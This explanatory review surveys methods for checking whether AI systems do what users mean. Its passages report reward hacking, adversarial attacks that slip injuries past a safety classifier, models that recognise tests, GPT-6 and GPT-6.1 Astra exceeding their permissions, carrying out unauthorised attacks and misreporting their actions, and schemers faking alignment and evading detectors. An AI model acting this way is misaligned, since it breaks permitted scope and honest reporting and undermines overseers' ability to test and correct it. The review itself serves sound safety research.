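Developers can also keep updating the reward model as the assistant changes. Gao and colleagues calculated, under some simplifying assumptions, that this should help, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports significant improvements from retraining the reward model on reweighted data during training. Developers could go further by having simulated users judge every new batch of replies. The problem remains without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes methods that train an assistant directly on people's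 preferences.

In a later experiment of the same kind, Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much a penalty for unusual behaviour helps. The assistant's true score started at 16.37 and fell to 9.16 when it optimised the proxy without a penalty. With the usual KL penalty the score was 16.81, and with the χ² penalty from their theorem it was 16.94. The penalties prevented the drop but left the assistant only slightly better than when it started. Developers who use such a penalty with an imperfect reward model can probably expect similar results.

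All these scores are relative to the simulated preferences. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work, because their experiment leaves out a second gap, between the judgments people give and what they intend. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even the "true" reward in such experiments may not be something anyone wants. Laidlaw and colleagues decided not to train an assistant on their "true" reward because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

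Whoever writes a simulated user's preferences also writes the process that turns them into answers, including the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal that process in a real person. A learner that assumes the right kind of mistakes will score perfectly on simulated users but could still misread a real user who makes different ones. Because simulated users are an easier problem than real ones, failing on them is a good reason to reject a learner, while succeeding mostly justifies a harder test.

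### When a short test is enough

Developers need hundreds of millions of tests only if they assume nothing about the robot. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for conditions under which a few questions would be enough, like a driving test that any robot could take.

They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses whatever its own reward function rates highest. They also assume that its reward is a weighted sum of features that it shares with the human tester:

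R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here φ₁ might be the number of receipts still on the desk and φ₂ the area of clear surface. The human and the robot use the same features and can differ only in the weights w. The human's weights are known.

The answer to each question "Would you rather have outcome A or outcome B?" then rules out some weights. If the robot prefers A, its weighted sum must be higher for A than for B, which is a linear inequality in the weights. With enough of these inequalities, all the remaining weights lead to behaviour that is best by the human's standards. Many of the possible questions are redundant, and the test consists of the rest.

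One of their examples is a robot crossing a small island. The human gives 50 points for reaching the goal, −1 for each square of land and −50 for each square of water. Two questions are enough to test the robot. One checks that it prefers reaching the goal to wandering on land, and the other that it prefers walking on land to walking in water. Any rational robot that answers both correctly will cross the island correctly from any square, including squares the questions didn't cover.

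This proof shows how much developers gain from knowing what kind of system they are testing. A further theorem assumes that the tester can construct any environment and see everything the robot would do in it. Two environments are then enough to check a rational robot, to within a chosen margin, in every environment with the same states and human reward function.

The test depends heavily on its assumptions, however. A robot that also cares about the age of papers, a feature missing from the test, could answer every question about receipts and clear surfaces correctly and still throw away the old will. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption. They reply that features can be as complicated as necessary, that robots can sometimes detect when one is missing, and that an approximate test still has some value.

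Rationality matters just as much, because it connects the robot's answers to its later actions. If developers can only watch what the robot does, exact verification is impossible, since the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same situation. Neural networks trained on examples are not guaranteed to be rational in this sense.

Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulation where the human's weights had to be inferred from preferences. With a simulated human, the best tests perfectly separated aligned reward functions from misaligned ones, and one of them needed only six questions. In a first pilot with real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time. This is only pilot evidence, but one would expect a drop, because the simulated human's preferences did come from a weighted sum and real people's may not.

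### Searching for failures

Developers can pay people to search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued short extracts from fan fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The researchers counted any injury the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

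The researchers trained the classifier on labelled extracts, then hired people to write descriptions of injuries that it would miss, and trained it again on those. They also gave these writers a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. They set the classifier so strictly that it also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations.

On a random test set containing 2,447 injuries, the original classifier and the final one, which had all the extra training, each missed two, while an intermediate version missed three. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, two misses in 2,447 put the failure rate below about 0.26%. The random test did not show a difference between the classifiers, even though it involved labelling 100,033 extracts. But attackers using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to beat the original classifier and 26 minutes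 to beat the final one.

Training against attacks had therefore made the classifier harder to fool, though its ordinary error rate did not show this. But a failure every 26 minutes is still far from the reliability the researchers wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes some of the successful attacks. One used a gentle, romantic tone to describe a man sitting in his fireplace while flames lapped at him. In another, a character had to press a button before a timer ran out or a crate would crush her legs, and the continuation mentioned only that the timer ran out.

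The second example is partly a failure to understand the story, and today's models would surely do better on it than a small classifier from 2022. The researchers also suggested that the classifier failed because they had retrained it only a few times, and because attackers who were rewarded for low scores tended to write borderline injuries rather than obvious ones. This one attempt doesn't show that the approach can't work.

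Even the target was hard to define. Astral Codex Ten reports that the labellers needed an eight-page document on what counted as an injury. It included hurting a vampire but not hurting a zombie. "Nobody gets hurt" is a much simpler wish than "tidy my desk", and real users don't provide such detailed definitions with their requests.

Attackers testing a robot that learns from simulated users would try to invent simulated desks on which the robot goes wrong. A successful attack is very informative. If the attackers find nothing, developers learn only that these people, with these tools, found no failures in the time they had. Developers can't calculate a failure rate from that.

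### Systems that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the robot behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Language models can often detect when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts one fact from a model's internal activity, on six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt typical of real use, the probe at each model's best layer would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about whether a prompt is a test, though the signal is not very clear, and the probe can't show whether it affects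 their behavior.

The consequences are easy to calculate for the worst case. Suppose a model recognises a fraction t of tests and always behaves well when it does. If its failure rate is f when it doesn't suspect anything, the tests will show a failure rate of

(1 − t) × f

Suppose the model always passes when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes 90% of tests, 300 passes put its failure rate when it doesn't recognize a test below 10%, instead of the 1% they would establish if it recognized none. If it recognizes every test, even 300 million passes establish nothing about that rate. Simulated users could make tests easier to recognize than they need to be, because a user who politely explains everything at the start is a clue that the conversation is a test.

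A model that suspects a test might also behave worse, because it may believe its actions have no real consequences. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. In some runs the model reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope, then went ahead because it judged the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This is discouraging for a "do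 what I mean" AI, because the model seems to have understood what the instructions meant and still not followed them.

Tests can still catch serious faults in the most advanced models. Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A desk robot with the same faults would move on to the filing cabinet without permission and then tell the user it had only touched the desk.

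OpenAI could find this out without a representative sample of users. If a fault appears in one run in ten, thirty varied tests have a 96% chance of showing it at least once. The same thirty tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 100 million requests. If developers retrain a model until it passes the tests it failed, they will need new tests to find out whether they have removed the fault or only trained the model to pass the old tests.

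## What proof and inspection of the learned model can establish

Testing a robot on many desks shows developers only how it treats those desks, even if it tidies them all correctly. A proof can cover every case. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program works on every possible list. The proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do, which is easy to give for sorting: the output has the same items as the input, and no item comes after a larger one.

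Nobody has such a statement for "tidy my desk". The theorem would have to be something like "for every desk and every request, the robot does what the user meant", with "what the user meant" defined mathematically. Developers use simulated users because they can't write that definition. If they could, they could train the robot on it directly.

Developers could instead define intent as whatever a particular simulated user would say. A simulated user is a program, so this definition is exact, and developers could in principle prove that a robot always satisfies it. But a robot could also satisfy it by disguising a half-shredded stack of receipts well enough to fool the simulated user.

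The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, needs a definition of this kind for its own plans. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, any well-defined function that scores a model's outputs would do, even a slow and impractical one. The researcher favours an AI that keeps users safe and leaves hard questions to their future selves. Defining that exactly would require separating making the world good from making the user think it is good, which he calls a real technical problem. He also calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

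A theorem about a learner could establish any of three things:

| What the theorem shows | What someone has to define first | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| The learner follows its algorithm | The algorithm | Hibbard's Proposition 2 |
| The learner's predictions approach a person's behaviour | The range of people the learner considers | Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's bound |
| The learner's rule matches what the user means | What the user means | None |

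Brown and colleagues' short alignment test comes closest to the last row, but it takes the human's reward function as given.

### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved that a program can learn to act like a person while rarely needing that person's help. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the world restarts after every attempt. An assistant that shreds a user's receipts can't undo the mistake, so it needs a guarantee that holds without restarts. Developers could train the assistant in a simulation that does restart, but Cohen and colleagues point out that many environments are too hard to simulate accurately.

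Their imitator works like this:

1. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the user. Each gives the probability of every action in every situation, and each has a prior weight.
2. When the user acts, the imitator updates the weights. It learns nothing about the user from its own actions.
3. It keeps the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ahead of it, where α is a small number that the developers choose.
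4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These lowest probabilities often add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it lets the user choose.

Suppose the imitator has kept two hypotheses, that the user discards old papers and that the user discards unwanted ones.

| | Chance of binning it, if users discard old papers | Chance of binning it, if users discard unwanted papers | Imitator bins it unasked | Imitator keeps it unasked | Imitator asks |
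|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope from last spring | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Will from 1998 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The imitator handles the envelope alone and nearly always asks about the will, without anyone having told it that wills are important.

If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives an action can't be higher than the user's real probability of taking it. When the imitator asks, the user chooses the action, so the user's real probability applies. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the overall probability of an action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the user's. For example, if θ is 0.9 and the user bins old wills 5% of the time, an old will handled by the imitator ends up in the bin at most 9.5% of the time. The bound also means that the imitator never does anything the user would certainly not do.

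Developers therefore need the true hypothesis to stay on the list. If its prior weight is w, it stays for ever with probability at least

1 − α/w

They also need the imitator to stop asking so much. If A is the number of possible actions and θₜ is the chance of asking at step t, then

expected value of θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The right-hand side is finite, so the imitator must ask questions less and less often, though it may never stop. If its chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, it would ask about 200 questions in its first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in its first million.

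Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each choice has four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The agent varies her choices with fixed probabilities that she couldn't write down, and a client quits if the choices clearly stop matching that client's taste. The imitator considered 531,441 (3^12) hypotheses. At one point, the hypotheses it had kept assigned one combination of features probabilities from 11% to 44%, so it chose that combination without consulting her only 11% of the time. Over 32,768 steps, with around 12,300 requests for a restaurant, it consulted the agent about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

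This is much better than the theorem guarantees. With equal prior weights and the α they used, 10^(−14), the right-hand side of the bound is about 2 × 10^50. The sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a run of that length.

Another of their theorems limits how likely a bad event becomes when the imitator replaces the user. It has the same problem, because the factors of (1 + θ) multiply from step to step. With the travel agent's numbers, the limit is informative only for events that the agent herself would cause with a probability below 1 in 10^(10^19).

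A larger α would lower the bound on questions, but α has to stay below w. If developers set α to a hundredth of w, the bound grows roughly as 1/w⁴. If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, then each extra bit needed to describe the user multiplies the bound by 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. They suggest starting with a period in which the user makes all the decisions. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single decision nearly doubles the weight of the true hypothesis.

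The theorems also assume that the true description of the user is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. They think it plausible that a good approximation would be enough, but haven't proved it. Simulated users help because they are programs, so developers can include them in a list of programs. But the theorem would then be about the simulated user, including its mistakes, rather than a real one, and if the simulated user's code ran to billions of bits, its prior weight would be so small that the bounds would be useless.

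### Guaranteed safe AI

Verifying an assistant that plans requires a theorem about the consequences of its actions as well as one about imitation. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a programme for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

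The programme looks promising for narrow requirements. Developers might prove that no paper enters the shredder unless the user has pressed a button, provided that the button and the shredder work as modelled. Proving that no paper the user still wants enters the shredder is much harder, because someone has to define "wants". The proof also doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as a draught that blows the receipts into the wastebasket for the cleaners to empty.

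In 2024 Anthropic judged that it was probably infeasible to prove mathematically that an AI system would be safe in the real world. It proposed aiming instead for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Leading developers have not moved closer to proof since. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described even a rigorous argument from evidence as an aspiration.

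Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has a more basic doubt about proofs concerning a learned model of the world. One strategy is to define the objects in three-dimensional space exactly, translate the AI's understanding into those terms, and then prove theorems about what the AI is trying to do. Byrnes thinks this is an unpromising start because much of what people care about isn't an object in a place, including honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell and even daytime. Similarly, being in the right order for a tax return is a property of a stack of receipts, with no location of its own.

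John Wentworth, whose work Byrnes had in mind, replied that the concepts he hopes to define don't need a location. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is roughly that the world leads many different minds to learn certain concepts. On his account, a concept is natural because it captures information that shows up in many places. If it is bright outside your house, it is probably bright outside your office too, and "daytime" names the information those places share. If intent were natural in this way, a learned model would probably contain something close to the human concept, and people might define it well enough to prove things about it.

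Byrnes then asked how this would work for something new, such as somebody asking his permission to make emulations of human minds. To decide whether he cares about emulations, he would try out analogies, perhaps read some philosophy, and notice how he reacted. He doubted that deciding what to value differs from any other kind of thinking, so an AI that could predict his answer would need something like a whole human mind inside it. Wentworth weakly expected that the part of the mind that generates human values can be separated from the rest. If Byrnes is right, a proof about intent in new cases would have to cover a mind as complicated as the user's, which is close to Wyeth's reason for thinking alignment needs an upload.

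### Estimating rare failures without samples

The Alignment Research Center has an easier goal than proof. It wants to calculate a good estimate of how often a model will fail, using the numbers inside the model (its *weights*) instead of watching what it does.

Its researchers call such an estimate *mechanistic*, a word they admit they can't define exactly. The main rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. The overview illustrates this with the problem of estimating how many whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. Suppose you check 100 of them and 60 do. Sampling would give an estimate of 60% for all of them. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect 50% and treats each number as unrelated to the others, so the 100 results change only their own share of the total and the estimate stays almost exactly at 50%.

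This matters for a model that might behave well only when it detects a test. Its good behaviour in a million tests would not count as evidence about the next request, so behaving well just for the tests would give it no advantage.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the numbers are related. The organisation hopes that there is always a reason for such a relationship, which someone can give the estimator as "advice". Likewise, a neural network that behaves strangely should have some structure that explains it. To recognise strange behaviour, researchers need to know what a network without such structure does. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of networks with nearly independent outputs as that baseline.

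Progress has come mainly from choosing simpler problems. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about Alignment Research Center's earlier work, reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. The team then moved to networks with random weights, and to the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. The center's *Competing with sampling* describes progress with random networks and with trained two-layer networks.

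The strongest result so far is in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer of units feeds into the next. The paper estimates the average output of a random network over random inputs without running the network. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. The paper's method instead starts with a description of how the inputs vary and works out how each layer changes it, until it becomes a description of the outputs.

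For a network n units wide and a permitted error of ε, the two methods take time proportional to

sampling: n²/ε²  mechanistic estimate: n/ε²

so the mechanistic method is about n times faster for wide networks, though it copes less well with depth. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the calculations. (It was often slower by the clock, because nobody had tuned it to the hardware.)

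The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much computation as a million samples take, the new method sometimes estimated the probability of a one-in-100-million event to within 30%. To establish a failure rate that low by testing alone, developers of a tidying robot would need 300 million successful tests.

But these networks have random weights, so they contain no learned model of what a user means that could be right or wrong. In a trained network, details that the method ignores can become important, and the researchers don't yet know how to specify which ones it should track. According to the overview, they don't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". For now, Alignment Research Center is also improving its methods for the random case, through *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* and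 a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

Developers may also have to watch the network throughout training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a finished network were scrambled like that, studying its weights would be hopeless. The organisation therefore plans to record each new piece of structure as training adds it.

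The estimator also needs to know what inputs to expect. How often people ask for help with homework, for example, is a fact about people, so someone has to measure it. The overview argues that it is safe to learn this from samples, because nothing has shaped nature to fool us, as training may have shaped a model. Simulated users resemble both nature and the model. They supply the inputs, as people would, but their requests come from a program that was also shaped by training. Developers could therefore give the estimator an exact description of those requests instead of samples. With either method, the estimate would cover only the kinds of request that simulated users make.

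For evaluator prediction, the most useful tool would be *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which is meant to detect whether an output looks good for the right reasons. It might reveal, for instance, that a reporter's answer that "all the receipts are there" was based on how the photograph looks rather than on where the receipts are. The overview admits that it can't begin to explain how this would work, and says nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture.

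### Looking for intent inside a model

Other researchers look for particular ideas inside trained models. For example, they might fit a linear probe to predict, from a robot's internal activity, whether the user still needs a piece of paper. Simulated users with hidden goals suit this method because developers know those goals and can check the probe's predictions against them.

Developers can check whether the robot uses the information a probe finds by changing that part of the robot's internal activity. If they switch the signal from "needed" to "not needed" and the robot throws the receipts away, it was probably relying on the signal.

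Even then, the signal might mean "the user would complain if this went missing" rather than "the user needs this". The two would match in ordinary cases. Developers can tell them apart using cases in which the simulated user is mistaken, such as the stack padded with blank paper. But they have to think of the mistake first, so they are again generalising from a sample, this time by testing a probe instead of a robot.

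A 2025 experiment shows that inspection can still uncover evaluator prediction. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. They then asked four teams, who didn't know this, to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams found the hidden objective, using a mixture of interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show that looking inside the model was enough. A goal installed on purpose may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

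Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, divides worries about interpretability into practical and fundamental ones. The practical worry is that people need to know they haven't missed anything important, and current methods are very far from giving them that assurance. The fundamental worry is that a very capable system may think with concepts people can't grasp, or that some of what it does may have no shorter explanation. He still considers the work useful, and thinks AI systems could speed it up because it is relatively easy to check whether an explanation predicts what a model does.

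Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before answering. If a robot writes "the user won't open the drawer", developers don't need a probe to detect that prediction. But Carlsmith notes that the written reasoning is already often unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what led to the answer.

### Combining behaviour with inspection

Carlsmith's main concern is that developers can't safely test whether an AI would seize power if it could. They have to get this right without a trial run, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". He breaks the task into four steps:

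1. Get the AI to follow instructions wherever it is safe to test this, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking.
3. Make sure that its good behaviour carries over to situations that are too dangerous to test.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

He expects the last step to be comparatively easy, because sabotage and the like plainly violate most reasonable instructions.

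Carlsmith is optimistic about how much people could learn about an AI from its behaviour alone. Psychologists' experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited, but developers can test an AI in an enormous range of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each round of training. He thinks this may soon let people trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they would trust a human to turn down a chance to take over the world. He adds that this greater trust may not be enough, because what matters is whether the AI is actually safe.

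For the third step, he imagines an AI that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout training, it could press a button to get more computing power, and its developers taught it not to. The developers can learn a lot about whether it will press the button when it meets a Dolphins fan by keeping fans of several other teams out of the training and checking whether the AI behaves well the first time it meets each group.

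The same method would work for desks. Developers could leave out kitchens, then workshops, then classrooms, and check whether the robot gets each one right on its first attempt. The sample size is then the number of kinds of room, not the number of desks. If the robot gets 20 new kinds right in a row, developers can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 14% of kinds, provided that the next kind comes from the same source as the 20. Carlsmith worries that real power may be unlike anything developers can safely practise with.

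All this depends on the AI not faking, which Carlsmith considers the hardest step. A deceptively aligned AI, or "schemer", tries to behave exactly as a trustworthy one would. Developers might test it with a fake chance to escape, but a clever enough AI may realize the chance is fake. Inspection could help by revealing the pretence, or by letting developers change what the AI believes about its situation.

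If developers train an AI until a scheming detector stops going off, they may teach it to hide its scheming better. Carlsmith thinks it is much safer to keep the detector out of training and use it only to check the result, although repeating the check too often could have the same effect.

His scheme is mainly meant to prevent catastrophe. A robot that misunderstands which receipts to keep hasn't gone rogue, and it might pass all four steps. But developers can usually recover from that kind of mistake and learn from it, so ordinary misunderstandings are an easier problem for the same methods.

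### Safety cases

Since no single method is sufficient, developers have started to combine the evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It said these would ideally be full safety cases, but acknowledged that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

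The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which training can't go ahead. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. This is close to Carlsmith's advice about detectors. The guidelines cover only this type of training, not the use of the finished model.

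According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, somebody outside the team that wrote a safety case must also write a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new discovery, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases. It also says that during research OpenAI "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so the company depends heavily on isolating its models and believes frontier training should have no live internet access. Its case for safety therefore depends partly on restricting what a model can do, regardless of what the model has learned.

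Developers of the tidying robot might claim in a safety case that it destroys something important in fewer than one request in 10,000. They could support this with tests showing that it misunderstands fewer than 1% of requests, and with a second AI that checks its plans and catches 99% of the misunderstandings. The checker would then miss 1% of them, which gives a combined rate below 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But the 99% has to hold for the mistakes the robot actually makes. If both AIs learned from the same simulated users, and none of those users had a child's drawing on the desk, the robot might plan to throw the drawing away and the checker might approve the plan.

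## Designs that need less to be proved

If the robot asks before throwing away a child's drawing, it matters much less that neither the robot nor its checker has learned the right rule about drawings. Developers can rely less on the learning step by having the robot ask the real user, making it cautious about things the sample didn't cover, widening the sample, or building a system that doesn't model people at all.

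### Checking with the user

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, proposes an AI that does "what I mean and checks". He compares it to a good employee. When the boss first asks for a report, the employee says which report they will write, where they will find the figures and when they will finish. Even if the employee is sure the boss secretly wants a holiday, they don't clear the boss's calendar without asking.

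Herd's AI learns what people tend to mean by their instructions, but its goal is to follow those instructions, not to give people whatever it thinks they want. Such a robot would leave the user's cigarettes alone. It would also stop when told to, because "stop" is an instruction.

Suppose the robot misunderstands one request in ten but describes its plan before acting. If the user spots 95% of the misunderstandings, only one request in 200 goes wrong. Developers would still have to measure how often users spot misunderstandings, but they could do that by showing real users some plans already known to be wrong, which is much easier than verifying that the robot has learned the right rule.

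The user can only object to what the robot includes in its description of the plan. "I'll throw away the old papers" sounds fine to someone who has forgotten that the pile contains a will. The robot therefore needs to know which items to mention, so checking with the user doesn't remove the need for a good model of the user.

Checking also uses up the user's patience. In the experiment with photographs, people answered about three of the trained assistant's questions before stopping. If a robot is right 999 times in 1,000, a user who makes ten requests a day will wait 100 days, on average, for a bad plan, and will probably have stopped reading the descriptions by then.

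Herd admits that an AI could take instruction-following to an extreme, for example by killing its user after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it. He also accepts that questioning an AI doesn't help if it is already deceiving people. He hopes AI will improve slowly enough for people to question it, shut it down and rebuild it while its mistakes are still survivable. He thinks pausing development would probably be wiser, but expects developers to try something like his proposal anyway.

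Developers could save the user some effort by using the model of intent only to flag doubtful plans. Arbital suggests that this is less likely to go wrong than letting the model produce plans. Suppose a simple planner makes a bad plan for 5% of requests, and the model flags 99% of the bad plans and 2% of the good ones. The user then checks about seven plans in a hundred, and one request in 2,000 leads to a bad plan that the user never checks.

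This works only if the planner isn't optimised to avoid the flags. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano described a similar filter that would learn to recognise instructions a person might strongly object to. He expected it to catch most of them, but agreed that something might go wrong if the AI optimised its plans to get past it. Developers who retrain the planner until the flags stop would be optimising it to avoid them.

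### Replacing most checks with predictions

Christiano proposed consulting the real user only occasionally and otherwise acting on a predicted answer, which would save even more effort. He thought that without this, the demand for human decisions could grow exponentially. If each decision required help from three AI systems, and each of those needed a human decision, one decision would become 243 after five rounds.

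He made two claims about the modified machine. The weak claim, described earlier, is that the machine fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or the original machine would have failed too. The strong claim is that, if the human behaves sensibly, a prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause such a failure.

Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, with some conditions. One is that people must answer the same way even though they don't remember the previous 99 questions, which the machine answered for them. A user who returns to their desk after a machine has predicted their decisions for months may not recognise the filing system or know how to handle the next letter.

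His main objection to the strong claim is an example with ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" for each. The tenth contains white balls. The AI again predicts "red", which is reasonable given the data but obviously wrong to the person. The prediction stops being reliable when the right answer depends on something the earlier answers didn't reveal. The robot could fail in the same way the first time it finds an old will.

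Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a person makes about once in 100 rounds. It might be "Wait, where are the letters from my mother?" A prediction that the person won't make the remark is right 99% of the time, so a machine that always chooses the most likely answer never predicts it. If the rounds are independent, the probability that a real person would make the remark at least once in 1,000 rounds is more than 99.99%. A machine that drew its answers at random from the predicted probabilities would avoid this error if those probabilities were right.

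Christiano argued earlier in the discussion that most wrong predictions lead to ordinary mistakes, not to an AI pursuing goals of its own. He made an exception for an AI that believes it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human, because its predictions could then be very strange.

This stemmed from a disagreement about what is easy to learn. Yudkowsky thought it might be much easier to build an AI that makes a burrito with few side effects, and reports any large ones it expects, than one that predicts what people would think of every consequence of making the burrito. Christiano doubted that an AI could avoid harm without predicting what its user would call harm. Yudkowsky has the better case when the task is making a burrito, but Christiano's doubt is hard to answer when the task involves a desk, where moving one sheet of paper can be a large or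 a trivial side effect depending on what the user needs it for.

Occasionally consulting real users, at random, also tests the machine's predictions on real requests, an advantage that neither of them stressed. Developers then don't have to assume that simulated requests resemble real ones. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 correct predictions in a row would show that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong. If the machine consults people about 1% of requests, it needs three million requests to test that many predictions. A million households making ten requests a day would produce those in less than a day. Old wills would still be rare in this sample, and the machine would consult the real user about only 1% of them.

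### Caution about the unfamiliar

A robot can do better with the tenth barrel if it knows that the earlier answers don't cover it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method for this, the one Shah had in mind when he described treating a written objective as evidence about the true one.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt and writes a reward function that works well there. The function doesn't mention lava because she never thought of it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through lava.

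Their method assumes that Alice probably wrote a function that works well on the maps she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the amount of true reward a robot would collect on the training maps by following the written function, and β measures how good Alice is at writing such functions. If two possible true rewards differ only in how bad lava is, V is the same for both, because there is no lava on the training maps. The written function therefore gives no evidence for one over the other, and the robot keeps whatever uncertainty about lava its prior contained.

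A robot can be uncertain about the value of lava and still enter it. Suppose the tidying robot gains 1 point for clearing some space and considers three equally likely values for throwing away a drawing: −10, 0 and +10. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises its expected score will throw the drawing away to gain the point. A robot that plans for the worst case will leave the drawing alone, because throwing it away could score −9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with risk-averse planning.

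The experiments used simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, one sensor's readings for lava resembled those for the target, and the other's resembled those for grass. The literal robot sometimes went to the lava. The cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The instructions "discard old papers" and "discard unwanted papers" pose the same problem, because they have the same result until the papers include the will, which is old but wanted.

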